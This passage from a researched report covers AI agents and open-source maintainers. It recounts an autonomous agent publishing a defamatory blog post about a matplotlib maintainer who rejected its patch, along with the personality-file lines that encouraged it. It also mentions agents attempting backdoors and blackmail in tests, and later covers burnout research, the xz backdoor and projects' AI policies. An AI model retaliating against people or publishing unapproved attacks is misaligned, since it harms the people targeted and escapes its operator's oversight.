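If this account is true, most of the steps that led to the attack were routine. A scheduled job would have picked up Shambaugh's comment. The agent already had instructions to respond and to blog about such exchanges, and nobody had to approve the text before it went online. The operator's instructions left the tone to the agent, which had its personality file, SOUL.md, as a guide.

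The version of the instructions the operator released begins by telling the agent that it is important and "a scientific programming God!" Under the heading "Don't stand down", it tells the agent not to let humans or AI bully or intimidate it. Other lines tell it to have strong opinions, call things out and support free speech. Each line could pass for ordinary style advice. But when the agent's patch was refused, together they encouraged it to believe that it was right, that it was being bullied and that it should speak up.

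The file also forbids being "an asshole" or leaking private information, followed by "Everything else is fair game." That rule did not prevent the attack. The operator's file lacks the instruction in OpenClaw's template to check before taking public actions that nobody requested.

Shambaugh found only plain English in it. Nothing in it looks like a jailbreak, a prompt written to get a model past its safety training. Jailbreaks often involve layers of role play or strings of odd characters. He had earlier written that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a post for someone who asked through their websites. One of his readers thought this proved little, because instead of requesting a manipulative hit piece, a user would ask for an emotional argument against discrimination, which a chatbot might well supply. Either way, the operator would not have needed any special skill to get this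 result.

### Whether the agent acted alone

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator directing or approving it. He gives a 20% chance that the operator ordered the attack or saw it happening and approved it, and a 5% chance that a person posing as an AI wrote the post or got it from a chatbot. These figures are his judgement of the evidence, and nobody can calculate them.

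A person posing as an agent would have struggled to keep up the account's pace. GitHub activity data shows it working at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. According to Shambaugh, it published the attack eight hours into that stretch. The research and the long posts also followed one another too quickly for someone working by hand. As evidence for a human, he notes that nobody had seen an attack of this type before. He also cites an early Tsinghua University study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which estimated that 54% of the activity there came from people pretending to be bots.

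Round-the-clock activity doesn't show who decided on the attack, because the operator could have sent the agent a message at any point. On that question Shambaugh has to rely on smaller clues:

- The attack has the habits of AI prose, while the operator's statement has spelling mistakes, a wandering style and the curly apostrophes of a word processor. This suggests that the operator did not type the attack, but a model would have produced similar prose on the operator's orders.
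- In a GitHub comment, the agent wrote that the operator's guidance came only after the incident. The same comment seems to claim that the agent had deployed itself, and Shambaugh advises against putting much weight on it.
- The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which is odd behaviour if the operator was out to cause trouble.
- Shambaugh reasons that an operator who was paying attention would have removed the post after the apology. But The Register found that the post had gone and could not establish who had taken it down.

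The operator's conduct somewhat supports the view that the attack was deliberate. They stayed silent for six days, never explained why they had kept the agent running, and made what Shambaugh considers a half-hearted apology. They may have pretended the agent was autonomous to get attention while OpenClaw was in the news. Somebody also launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story becoming popular on Hacker News, a discussion site many programmers use. The operator would have had a financial motive if they had created it, but Shambaugh thinks opportunists unconnected to the agent are more likely to have done so.

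Even if the agent acted alone, it is unclear who wrote the personality file it acted on. Misspellings such as "1st ammendment" point to a person, but other lines read like a model's work, and OpenClaw agents can edit the file themselves. The operator said they did not know when "Don't stand down" and the line on free speech had appeared or changed, and mentioned that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. Shambaugh suspects that the operator wrote several lines and the agent added or altered others. An operator who wrote the combative lines could have predicted trouble, and even if the agent wrote them, the operator could have found them by opening the file.

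Sceptics reply that outsiders cannot check whether the agent acted on its own. Before the operator came forward, 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* concluded that there was no way to know whether MJ Rathbun was an autonomous agent or a human pretending to be one. A reader commenting on *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026) argued that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt.

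The operator's statement did not settle whether the agent acted on its own, since the operator could have invented both the statement and the personality file. The agent had posted its own copy of the file on its blog, and that copy matches the operator's apart from several missing lines at the end. But the operator could also publish on the blog, so the match is not independent confirmation. The statement is also carelessly written, with one denial reading "I did tell it what to say" where the operator apparently meant "did not". Shambaugh had asked to see the file's history, which would have shown how the wording developed, and he had no record of the agent's activity outside GitHub. The public evidence makes a purely human author unlikely, but it is much weaker on whether the operator ordered the attack.

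Shambaugh argues that it matters less than people think whether the operator ordered the attack. If the operator did, anyone can now have a stranger researched and defamed with little effort and little risk of being traced. If the agent acted unprompted, people who want such an attack should find it easy to get one. One person running a hundred agents could harass thousands of people. For Shambaugh, the post was the same in either case, and he had no one to complain to.

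The reader who made light of the chatbots' refusals thought authorship mattered a great deal, because vagueness about it lets people pass off deliberate abuse as a technical mishap. The objection is fair for prevention, since requiring operators to approve every public post would stop an agent from publishing an attack by accident but would not stop an operator who wanted the attack.

### The harm to Shambaugh and the project

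The attack turned a routine closure into days of work. Shambaugh spent hours that day drafting a public reply because he wanted his account online before people accepted the agent's version. Other maintainers had to answer the agent and then manage the many people commenting in the thread.

The post also did some damage to Shambaugh's reputation. About a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog instead of to his account of events or the full thread. This estimate reflects only what he happened to read, but it suggests that readers who saw only the agent's version often believed it. Shambaugh was unusually well prepared, because he had already removed his personal details from data brokers' files and knew that an AI agent had produced the post. A maintainer who thought an obsessed stranger had written it might have feared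 for their safety.

The attack failed to get the agent's code accepted. Shambaugh still takes the attempt seriously, and calls it an "influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper". Maintainers decide which code reaches everyone who installs their software, so someone who could intimidate them might get harmful code through. Nothing suggests that this patch was harmful, and the agent threatened nothing worse than publicity. When Shambaugh compares the attack with blackmail, which Anthropic's models had attempted in contrived tests, he is considering what an agent might do if it found a real secret. He believes that a similar attack would work today on the right person.

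The searchable record may cause the most lasting harm. Shambaugh wonders whether a chatbot that screens job applicants will find the post and report that he is prejudiced. He has not described that happening, but false information about the case began to spread within days.

On Friday 13 February the technology news site Ars Technica published an article about the attack. It contained false quotations from Shambaugh's blog, including a prediction that it would become harder to tell human intent from machine output. Benj Edwards, one of its two writers, told readers that he had been ill and in a hurry, and had mistakenly used ChatGPT's paraphrase of the blog instead of its words. Shambaugh's site blocks AI tools, and he had guessed that a chatbot invented the quotations because it could not open the page.

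Ars Technica withdrew the article the same Friday, according to 404 Media, or two days later, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. In its *Editor's Note* (2026), the site admitted "a serious failure of our standards". It later fired Edwards, as Futurism's *Drawing Lines* confirmed.

The invented quotations show how easily a person's words can change when a writer gets them through an AI tool. The examples 404 Media and Shambaugh give do not repeat the agent's accusations, so they are not evidence that ChatGPT treated the accusations as true. Shambaugh thinks accountability worked in the aftermath, because readers knew whom to blame and the publication had a reputation to protect. He could not put the same pressure on the agent's anonymous operator.

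Other accounts are further from the facts. Atoms' *When Algorithms Go Rogue* (2026), a web article dated 14 February, describes a personal assistant named Sham that published the attack on its own user's blog. When Shambaugh asked chatbots to research the case, their safety filters often cut the conversation short. His readers attributed some of these refusals instead to a phrase that makes Anthropic's models stop responding, which people had pasted all over the agent's GitHub pages.

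### How many cases there are

As of the end of November 2026, this is the only publicly documented case of an AI agent retaliating against a software maintainer for rejecting its work. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), an April study of AI systems misbehaving in real use, lists it alongside incidents of other kinds. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) warned in March that "Not all AI agents take rejection well" and cited Shambaugh's experience as an example.

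The count leaves out Wikipedia's dispute with an agent called TomWikiAssist, which did not involve a software project. It also leaves out other harm to open-source software, such as the malicious packages that Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) attribute to OpenAI's agents in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems*, and the attempted backdoor that The Hacker News described in *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

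One case is not enough to work out how often agents attack maintainers who reject their submissions, because nobody knows how many agent submissions maintainers have rejected. The number is probably large, since Raskin found many flagged pull requests closed without a merge. That count does not show how many came from unsupervised agents, however. If agents often responded to rejection with public attacks, more maintainers would probably have reported one by now. But some may have kept quiet, and others may never have found the post or realised that an agent wrote it.

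Shambaugh wrote in February that he was "just the first" and that the next thousand people would not be ready. No other maintainer has publicly documented such an attack in the nine months since. Maintainers seem more likely to face a stubborn argument than a personal attack. Daniel Stenberg told The Register that when he questioned or dismissed a report to curl, the sender almost always argued back. He suspected most senders were people forwarding a model's output, and he could not recall any of them attacking him personally.

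## What overload and hostility do to maintainers

Published attacks on maintainers are rare, but long queues and rude strangers are an ordinary part of maintaining popular software. Maintainers complained about both for years before AI agents arrived, and many say the work burned them out. Researchers use "burnout" in a fairly specific sense.

### How burnout develops

Burnout builds up when someone works under unrelieved stress for months. *BurnRiSc* (Sanko, Tian and Guizani, 2026) lists its three components as emotional exhaustion, cynicism and a reduced sense of accomplishment. A reviewer with all three has no energy for the next pull request, expects it to be worthless, and doubts that a careful review would do any good. Psychologists measure burnout with questionnaires such as the Oldenburg Burnout Inventory, which covers only exhaustion and disengagement because some researchers don't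 consider a reduced sense of accomplishment essential to burnout.

According to job demands–resources theory, burnout becomes likely when a job's demands outweigh its resources for a long time. Demands are the things that take effort, such as long hours, hard decisions or hostile people. Resources help the worker cope or make the effort worthwhile, and they include pay, colleagues, thanks and control over the work. Demerouti and colleagues, who proposed the theory in 2001, found that high demands were linked mainly to exhaustion and scarce resources mainly to disengagement. A maintainer could therefore burn out because the work grows or because its rewards shrink.

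Unpaid reviewers are short of most of these resources. An employee with too many reviews has a salary and a manager who can reassign some of them, but a volunteer usually has neither, as Sanko and colleagues point out. Volunteers are free to stop, but many find that hard. In *Burnout in Open Source*, the psychologist Miranda Heath (2025) describes open-source developers as strikingly conscientious and prone to guilt about requests they leave unanswered.

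Heath reviewed the academic literature, analysed about 50 pieces by community members, and interviewed developers (seven, according to It's FOSS's *Open Source Developers Are Exhausted, Unpaid, and Ready to Walk Away*). In a summary for a conference talk, Heath names six causes of burnout: difficulty getting paid, workload, unrewarding maintenance work, toxic behaviour, an excessive sense of responsibility, and pressure to prove oneself. Pay and rewarding work are resources that maintainers lack, while the other four causes are demands, some of which maintainers place on themselves. This method identifies the causes developers talk about, but it can't show how common burnout is or which cause matters most.

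### Volume and unpaid hours

Even without AI slop, the number of contributions "can feel like a denial of service attack on human attention", according to GitHub's *What to expect for open source in 2026* (2026). Many volunteers start reviewing after a day's paid work, which Heath calls a double shift. Ten hours of reviewing a week means two hours every weekday evening, before the maintainer has written any code.

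Tidelift, which paid maintainers to look after packages its customers used, surveyed hundreds of maintainers in late 2022. Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real* reports that 22% had quit maintaining a project and another 36% had considered it. Of these two groups combined, 54% said other things in their life and work took priority, 51% had lost interest, 44% cited burnout and 38% said the pay did not make the work worthwhile. About a quarter of all respondents therefore gave burnout as a reason, well below the headline figure of 58%. That figure also includes people who left one project but kept others.

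Tidelift surveyed maintainers again in mid-2024, and more than 400 answered. Of these, 60% were unpaid, according to Tidelift's *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work*. Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security* reports that 60% had quit or considered quitting. Half disliked being paid too little or nothing, 49% felt unappreciated, and 43% said the work added to their personal stress. DEVOPSdigest's *It's Not Enough to Just Hope for Secure Open Source Software* reports that 39% found users too demanding.

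These surveys probably attracted maintainers with strong views about their working conditions, and Tidelift had a commercial interest in maintainer pay. The surveys are mainly useful here as a baseline. Nearly six in ten respondents had quit or considered quitting before autonomous agents were sending many pull requests, so a similar figure today would not show that agents had made things worse.

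Pay would let some maintainers stop working a second shift after their day jobs, but funders can make demands too. Heath found that some developers feared a funder would start to decide what they worked on, and people with less control over their work are more likely to burn out.

### Entitlement and personal attack

Some users treat free software as a service they have paid for. Raman, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Stress and Burnout in Open Source*, tried to measure how often they become abusive. The researchers labelled 386 GitHub discussions by hand, 167 of which contained at least one toxic comment, and used half of their labelled data to train a program to recognise toxic language. They then ran it on 1,732,124 issues from one day a month between 2012 and 2018. It flagged about six issues per 1,000, and the rate fell over the period. They also found less toxicity in 50 projects with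 many corporate contributors than in 50 popular projects without corporate ties.

Despite the paper's title, these results concern language, not stress or burnout. The true rate could also be lower or higher than six in 1,000, because the program was inaccurate. Only half of the flagged issues that the researchers checked from a random sample were toxic, and in an earlier test the program found just 35% of the toxic discussions. Even a low rate can matter, since at six in 1,000 a maintainer who reads 2,000 issues a year would see about 12 toxic ones.

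*Did You Miss My Comment or What?* (Miller, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) examined 100 toxic GitHub issues and found insults in 55, entitled demands in 25 and arrogance in 21, with some overlap. The trigger was software that the user couldn't get to work in 34 cases and a technical disagreement in 22. About half of the comments targeted particular people. Anonymous trolls were less common than the researchers expected. New accounts wrote 13 of the comments, people who had reported problems before but had no public code wrote 39, and project members wrote 19, often in reply to somebody's demand. The researchers found their examples partly by looking for locked or deleted discussions and mentions of a code of conduct, so these proportions may not hold for GitHub as a whole.

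An entitled demand gives a maintainer another task, and guilt if they decline it. A personal attack may ask for nothing, but it can hurt people who see their code as a measure of their worth, as Heath says many developers do. Attacks hurt most when a maintainer has nobody to share them with. Interviewees in *Sustaining Maintenance Labor for Healthy Open Source Software Projects through Human Infrastructure* (2024) described aggressive pull request authors, and the study notes that a project's only maintainer can become the target of all its harsh feedback.

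Moderating hostile discussions adds to maintainers' work, according to *Nip it in the Bud* (2023), which also cites research linking incivility to lower motivation and productivity. In 58 of the 100 cases that Miller and colleagues studied, maintainers or others tried to discuss the complaint. The discussion became constructive in 32 of these and more toxic in 19. Discussion helps often enough to give maintainers a reason to keep trying, but staying polite to hostile people is a known risk factor for burnout.

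Open hostility seems uncommon when maintainers reject AI-generated work. Raskin found that authors protested in 4.1% of pull requests that maintainers flagged as slop, and that figure includes people who only questioned the decision.

### What reviewing used to give back

Most maintainers consistently rank making an impact, learning and doing something creative above getting paid, according to the Linux Foundation's *Open source maintainers*. Reviewing can offer some of this, particularly when a newcomer improves and stays. An agent's pull request may take no longer to review than a beginner's and still be more tiring, because the reviewer gets so little in return. "And now am I supposed to bond with Claude or Gemini?" one mentor asked in an email that Afroz and colleagues quote.

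Lamb used to review other people's work at DataFusion as he would want them to review his. He felt the team owed a considered reply to anyone who had taken the trouble to learn the project and its programming language. When pull requests began arriving faster than the team could handle them, he could no longer work that way. He found this "deeply demotivating" and began to question the future of open-source software engineering.

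Lamb's account suggests how overload can lead to disengagement. The queue took up his time and kept him from treating contributors as he thought right. He is still reviewing, though, and does not say that he burned out. He describes only his own reaction, so his account doesn't show how many maintainers share it. De Icaza evidently does not, since he welcomes the AI-assisted fixes that users send to SwiftTerm.

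Lamb now tries to match his effort to the author's. Heath found that developers who had avoided burnout did the same, putting about as much work into a review as the author had put into the code. A polished description is no longer a sign of that effort, so a reviewer may guess wrong and give a sincere beginner the short reply meant for an unattended agent.

### How pressure on a maintainer let in the xz backdoor

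Overload can also make software less secure. Heath warns that exhausted maintainers miss flaws and fail to notice malicious collaborators. In the best-known case, an attacker gained control of a project whose maintainer was struggling to keep up.

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. Lasse Collin had maintained it largely alone when, in late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches. The following spring, the project's mailing list received messages under two other names, complaining about slow progress and pressing Collin to hand the project over to someone else. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health problems and that this was "an unpaid hobby project". He also mentioned that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. By early 2023 Jia Tan could merge changes and publish releases.

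Jia Tan hid a backdoor in the versions released in February and March 2024. On some Linux systems, it would have let the holder of a secret key run commands through SSH, the standard software for logging in to a server remotely. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor in late March after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than they should. By then the affected versions had reached mainly test and development editions of Linux.

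Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. Many investigators suspect that the people who complained belonged to the same operation, because they left almost no other trace online, but this is unproven. Collin might have accepted the help even if he had been well. Jia Tan had done good work for more than a year, and an overloaded maintainer is usually right to accept a capable colleague. Heath recommends bringing more people into projects. This is sensible advice, but the attacker exploited it, so a project that follows it still has to decide how much authority to give a newcomer, and how soon.

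Jia Tan spent more than two years on this one project. AI agents could let an attacker do the same with much less effort, by sending useful patches to many projects at once while other accounts pressure the maintainers. The long record of useful work that helped Jia Tan win trust is now easier to fake, and one Reddit commenter quoted by Afroz and colleagues already suspects people of building up realistic GitHub profiles for attacks on the software supply chain.

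### Whether agents cause burnout

Researchers have hardly measured whether agents' submissions burn out maintainers or drive them away, and most of the evidence is testimony. In *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world*, Frank Wiles (2026) writes that "We're burning out our maintainers and major contributors". Wiles sits on the steering council of Django, a widely used web framework, and is well placed to hear about such cases, but supports the claim with a graph of GitHub activity and no data on people's health.

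In the blogs, Reddit threads and emails they analysed, Afroz and colleagues identified 19 passages about the wellbeing of maintainers and mentors and 77 about volume. In one email, a mentor wrote that several groups in the Python community were taking the year off "due to burnout". Afroz and colleagues also surveyed 229 practitioners about which countermeasures they would adopt, but did not ask about burnout. Raskin found 439 flagged pull requests where the maintainer had given no reason, and suggests that fatigue may explain this. But some teams may have decided not to argue with such submitters, and two repositories accounted for 339 of the pull requests.

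Questionnaires are a poor way to fill this gap after the fact. Sanko and colleagues note that the people furthest into burnout are the least likely to answer, and that nobody can go back and survey maintainers as they were in 2023. They instead estimate burnout risk from 14 signs in a person's public GitHub activity, such as working at unusual hours, making fewer commits or using phrases like "completely drained". They compare each month's activity with the same person's past activity.

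They tested the method on 68 contributors, ten of whom had publicly said they were burned out. The score showed a sustained rise 6 to 15 months before six of the ten announcements, or eight if brief peaks are counted. But 11 of the 46 contributors in the comparison group also crossed the threshold, and some of them may have been burned out without saying so. The researchers had tuned the score on the same ten cases, so it might do less well on new people. When they left out each case in turn while tuning, seven of the ten still stood out.

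Nine of those ten people announced their burnout between 2016 and 2023, before agents were a significant source of pull requests, so maintainers burn out even without AI. To show that agents make burnout worse, a study would have to find more of it than there would have been without them.

AI tools also make the activity score harder to interpret. Sanko and colleagues mention that a language model may write a tired person's comments, and that a coding agent can keep making commits for someone who has lost interest. Slow merging also counts as a sign of exhaustion in the score, but a maintainer's own pull requests could wait longer because agents had filled the queue.

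The effect could even be positive for some maintainers, since an agent can handle tedious work. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) studied how GitHub's Copilot reviewer, introduced in 2025, affected maintenance work. They used difference-in-differences, comparing changes in projects that adopted the reviewer with changes over the same period in projects that didn't. Reviews of people's pull requests became more efficient, but projects received more submissions and the review workload rose. Over time, human contributions declined, while the increase in bots' pull requests persisted. The study measured work, not wellbeing, but the same method could be used for both.

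### A study that could show it

A randomised trial would give the clearest answer. Researchers could recruit several hundred projects that want help with agents' submissions, give a randomly chosen half a working limit or filter straight away, and have the rest wait six months. Without random assignment, the most desperate teams would adopt the measure soonest, and many of them might have recovered somewhat anyway.

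Maintainers in both groups would complete the Oldenburg inventory at the start and every three months. Suppose the average exhaustion score, on a scale from 1 to 4, fell from 2.8 to 2.5 in the projects that got help and from 2.8 to 2.7 in those still waiting. The help would then account for 0.2 points of the 0.3-point improvement. Researchers would have to count agents' submissions separately, because a limit also keeps out people. "Slop" labels would be an unreliable way to count them, since a tired maintainer may apply the labels more readily or stop applying them.

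The trial could also help separate the causes of strain if the researchers recorded review hours, hostile messages and the number of newcomers who returned. If exhaustion fell but disengagement did not, the measure would probably have reduced the workload without restoring what people used to enjoy about reviewing. Researchers would also need to survey maintainers who left, since otherwise a project could appear to recover because its most exhausted maintainers had gone.

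Departures are harder to study, because few people leave in any six months. If 10% of maintainers normally leave in a year and agents raise this to 15%, a study would need about 700 maintainers in each group to detect the difference reliably by the usual statistical standards, and more if many came from the same projects and shared a queue. Few overloaded teams would agree to wait a year for help. Instead, researchers would probably have to use public records to follow many projects, compare those where agents arrived early with those where they arrived late, and ask the people who left why.

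## Rules on AI contributions: bans, disclosure and human responsibility

An overloaded project can write a rule quickly, and many did so in 2026. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) searched 10,000 popular GitHub repositories and found 92 files solely about AI policy. Projects created eight of these files in 2025 and 84 in 2026, and they have already revised about half. Some policies ban anything an AI model helped to make, a few encourage using AI, and most allow it but hold a person responsible for the result.

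### Bans on all AI-generated code

QEMU, a program that lets one kind of computer imitate another, has one of the plainest bans. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) quotes the policy as it stood in February 2026. The project declines contributions "believed to include or derive from AI generated content", so maintainers can refuse a patch without proving where it came from. The operating system NetBSD presumes that a language model's output is "tainted code", which its developers may not add without written approval from the core team. Both rules exist because the copyright status of AI code is uncertain.

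Some bans cover text as well as code. The Zig programming language project bans all output from language models, "whether it be code or prose", which rules out AI-written bug reports. Hora and colleagues classified 281 policies and found that 42 forbid AI in code contributions and 15 forbid it in contributions of any kind.

A hosting site can set such a rule for everyone who uses it. Codeberg, a non-profit alternative to GitHub, recently changed its terms of service to ban contributions generated by language models, according to Raskin. Maintainers can reverse their own project's ban, but under a host's ban they might have to move the project elsewhere before accepting AI-generated patches.

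Projects have both loosened and tightened their rules on AI contributions. NetBox, a tool for documenting computer networks, removed its ban on AI-generated pull requests and wrote guidance for coding agents instead. Another project revised its policy to "explicitly forbid agents from interacting with our repository".

### Bans on unattended agents

matplotlib prohibits autonomous contributions, and this was the rule Shambaugh applied in February. According to Manita and Amari, maintainers can ban an account that breaks it and report the account to GitHub.

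LLVM also bars agents from contributing without a person involved. Contributors must read and review whatever a model wrote before asking anyone else to, and they must be able to answer questions about it. Manita and Amari take this to mean answering without consulting the model. They argue that LLVM therefore demands more than the EU's AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems but not that they demonstrate any understanding.

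SymPy's policy covered people using AI tools but did not mention unattended agents. Manita proposed an amendment on 13 February, two days after the agent's pull request to the project. The proposal was closed without being merged, and the issue was still open on 7 May. Other projects name specific software in their rules. Starship, a tool for customising the command line, prohibits contributions "via OpenClaw, or any other unsupervised autonomous agent".

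Hora and colleagues counted 26 explicit prohibitions of this kind. Many more policies have a similar effect, because 189 of the 281 require a person to take steps such as reviewing, testing and explaining the contribution. An unattended agent cannot meet that requirement, but a reviewer may not be able to tell that it is unattended. Shambaugh recognised that the contributor at matplotlib was an agent because its website described it as one. If an operator gives an agent a human name and an ordinary profile, maintainers have to infer from its behaviour whether anyone is checking its work.

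### Permission with a responsible person

The Linux kernel's developers ask for a human sign-off and an "Assisted-by" tag on patches written with AI. They recently dropped a requirement to name the model, to "avoid free advertising to proprietary software companies". If a particular model later turns out to copy licensed code, developers will therefore have a harder time finding the patches written with it.

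The Apache Software Foundation recommended a "Generated-by" label in June 2023 but did not require it. It hoped that software could eventually collect these labels into a record of the tools used for each release. OpenInfra, the foundation that supports the OpenStack cloud software, made the label mandatory in 2025 and added "Assisted-by" for lighter use. Apache's *AI Agents and AGENTS.md Files (Draft)* now proposes both labels. "Assisted-by" would mean that a person decided the substance, and "Generated-by" that the agent originated it. The draft is still under review and is not yet Apache guidance.

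Of the 281 policies that Hora and colleagues examined, 137 require disclosure of AI use, 13 say it is unnecessary, and the rest give no guidance. Projects that ask for disclosure disagree about its form. Kafka, a system for moving data between programs, accepts a "Co-Authored-By" line naming the tool. RustPython, a version of Python written in Rust, asks for "Assisted-by" and forbids the co-author line. Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages, tells contributors to remove AI co-author tags and take ownership of every line. An agent that sends patches to all three with the same settings will break at least one project's rules, even if its operator intends to disclose AI use.

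Other projects avoid AI-specific rules where they can. Oh My Zsh, a collection of command-line settings, says it is interested in accountability, not "policing tooling". At curl, contributors have the same duties on quality and licensing whether or not they use AI. Of the 67 projects they studied, Yang and colleagues put 13 in this group, 14 in a group that mainly prohibits AI, and 40 in a group that allows it within AI-specific limits.

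### What the policy surveys measure

Most popular projects still have no AI policy that researchers can find. Hora and colleagues found AI policies in 245 of the 2,000 most-starred repositories that met their criteria, about one in eight. They added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations, such as the Linux kernel and Apache. Of the combined 281 policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions.

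In May 2026, Hora and Robbes reported that 78% of 118 policies from 1,000 repositories allowed AI assistance. That figure and the higher one in the September study cannot establish a trend in either direction, although the September study presents the increase as a sign that projects are not becoming more restrictive. Both samples start from the most-starred repositories, so they overlap, but the later one adds less popular repositories and the 36 chosen projects.

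The later study also searched files of instructions for coding agents, which the earlier one did not. Projects that keep such files may be more open to AI than average. The categories also changed, from policies that "discourage" AI in the earlier study to policies that forbid it in the later one. The earlier category included the policy of the social network Mastodon, which said it did "not encourage" AI-assisted contributions. A policy this mild could therefore be counted as opposing AI in the earlier study but not in the later one, even if nobody had edited it.

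The choice of categories alone can shift the result by several points. Robles and German (2026), in *You can contribute if you*, reclassified the same 118 policies using a scheme with a separate category for regulated use, and found that 69% allowed AI. They also found a much higher share of bans in a list of 106 projects that volunteers had compiled for a discussion of AI policies.

| Study | Policies | Where they came from | Against AI |
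|---|---|---|---|
| Hora and Robbes | 118 | 1,000 most-starred repositories | 22% discourage it |
| Hora and colleagues | 281 | 2,000 most-starred repositories and 36 well-known projects | 14.9% forbid it in code |
| Robles and German | 106 | Volunteers' list | 36% prohibit any use |
| Yang and colleagues | 67 | Popular repositories and policies they linked to | 20.9% mainly prohibit it |

To find a trend, researchers would have to classify the same projects' policies as they stood on two dates, using the same categories. They would also have to include projects that had no policy on the first date, because most of the change so far has come from projects writing their first policy.

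### Review time and copyright

Of the 42 projects with AI bans that Robles and German studied, 34 cited the need to protect reviewers' time, 33 cited code quality and 24 cited copyright. A ban lets a maintainer close an AI-generated patch without first working out what is wrong with it.

The project also loses good patches, including the kind that de Icaza welcomes at SwiftTerm. The time saving depends on recognising AI work quickly, because a maintainer who takes 20 minutes to decide whether a model wrote a patch could have spent that time reviewing it.

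The copyright argument for bans is that a model trained on other people's code may reproduce some of it without its licence, and neither the contributor nor the maintainer would necessarily notice. QEMU's policy calls the legal status of AI output "ill-defined". Fifteen of the 42 projects that ban AI contributions add that contributors therefore cannot honestly sign a Developer Certificate of Origin.

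curl and the media player mpv require contributors to make sure that the project may use their code, but this gives contributors no way to find out where the model got it. The game engine Godot partly addresses the problem by presuming that changes of 15 lines or fewer are trivial, and it regards them as generally too small for copyright to apply. The typical pull request in Raskin's data changed 37 lines, so many would exceed that limit.

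Better models could weaken the arguments about review time and quality, but some objections don't depend on the quality of the code. Eight of the 42 projects object to how companies build and run the models. The phone operating system postmarketOS, for example, cites exploited workers, the use of creators' work without consent, and the energy and water that AI consumes.

### Newcomers and people who need AI help

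Maintainers review beginners' patches partly to develop future maintainers. Zig's developers argue that AI defeats this purpose, because reviewing a model's output does not help them gain "new, confident, trustworthy contributors". Robles and German found the same concern about learning in 14 of the projects that ban AI and 12 of the 34 that regulate it.

A project can protect this kind of learning without a general ban. LLVM forbids the use of AI tools on issues labelled "good first issue", and Hora and colleagues found two policy revisions that did the same for easy issues with instructions. Hugging Face's transformers does not allow generative AI for a first contribution. Ghostty, a terminal program, and Polars, a library for data analysis, exempt their maintainers from the limits that apply to outsiders. These rules are strictest where review is most valuable, which is with beginners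 who might stay. But this means they most restrict the people with the least experience, some of whom use AI because they find the project hard to understand.

AI can help those people contribute when they would otherwise give up. In a survey reported in *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026), 76% of respondents agreed that AI lowers barriers to contributing, and 80% said it made them more comfortable making a first contribution. The same study found that after repositories adopted AI, the number of people taking part rose modestly in the main group of projects but not consistently in the others. People who feel able to contribute may still not do so, or a project may not accept their contribution.

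Rules on communication may exclude more people than rules on code. Hora and colleagues found that 78 of the 281 policies forbid AI in comments, discussions or reviews, twice as many as permit it. Someone who programs well but struggles to write in English may need AI most when answering a reviewer. Directus, a system for managing website content, allows AI to "help draft, refine, or translate" messages. DuckDB, a database, lets its maintainers hide comments that they believe an AI wrote.

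According to Robles and German, NumPy, SciPy, SymPy and matplotlib all permit disclosed AI code but prohibit issue descriptions written by AI. Projects have a practical reason to be stricter about text than about code. Automated tests can expose at least some faulty code, but they cannot verify a bug report. Someone has to spend time trying to reproduce a reported bug to find out that it does not exist. This reason does not apply when a person has seen the bug and uses AI only to translate their description of it.

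### "Judge the code, not the coder"

The matplotlib agent used this slogan to argue that a maintainer should accept a sound patch no matter who wrote it. The principle has served open source well by protecting contributors from being turned away for their age, employer or nationality. Projects such as curl and Oh My Zsh apply part of it by holding contributions to the same standards whatever tool was used.

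However, reviewing code takes time, and reviewers use what they know about the author to decide how much to spend. They may need only a quick look at a trusted developer's patch, but they have to check a stranger's carefully. The author also matters after the merge, when somebody has to fix whatever the review missed. Oh My Zsh's policy still calls for a person who is accountable for the work, so it gives little support to unattended agents.

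The slogan is a stronger argument against a ban on all AI use. A developer who understands a patch, has tested it and will maintain it gives the project nearly everything it wants from a contributor. If the project still rejects the patch because a model generated it, the reason has to be copyright, ethics or the difficulty of telling this developer from others who claim to have done the same.

### How maintainers enforce the rules

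Maintainers cited a breach of an AI policy as a reason for flagging or closing 141 of the pull requests Raskin examined. Some contributors had not disclosed their use of AI, and some had used a model to write descriptions that the project wanted a person to write. Maintainers of click, one of the two projects with the most flagged pull requests, have cited a rule against any generative AI. The rule may have deterred some people, but others evidently still sent AI-generated work.

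Maintainers rarely cited clear proof of AI use. In seven cases, they pointed to a direct trace, such as an AI tool's signature on a commit. In 117, they gave no reason except that the work looked AI-generated. A project can avoid some of these judgements by writing rules about behaviour. The Requests project threatens to ban accounts that send pull requests in bulk "whether they belong to a human or not", so its maintainers only have to count pull requests to enforce the rule.

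Few contributors whose pull requests maintainers flagged as slop said that they had used AI. In the flagged pull requests that Raskin could check, contributors disclosed AI use at the outset in 13.9% of cases and after a maintainer asked in another 1.6%. In the remaining 84.5%, they never did. Not all of these contributors broke a rule, since many policies don't require disclosure and some of the work may have been human. The disclosure rate among all AI-assisted contributions could be higher, because people who disclose AI use may also be more careful and so less likely to have their work flagged.

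### Disclosure when dishonesty is cheap

When a project requires disclosure, a disclosure tells reviewers that a contributor used AI. If most people are honest, the absence of one suggests that the contributor did not, but that inference quickly becomes unreliable when people don't disclose their AI use.

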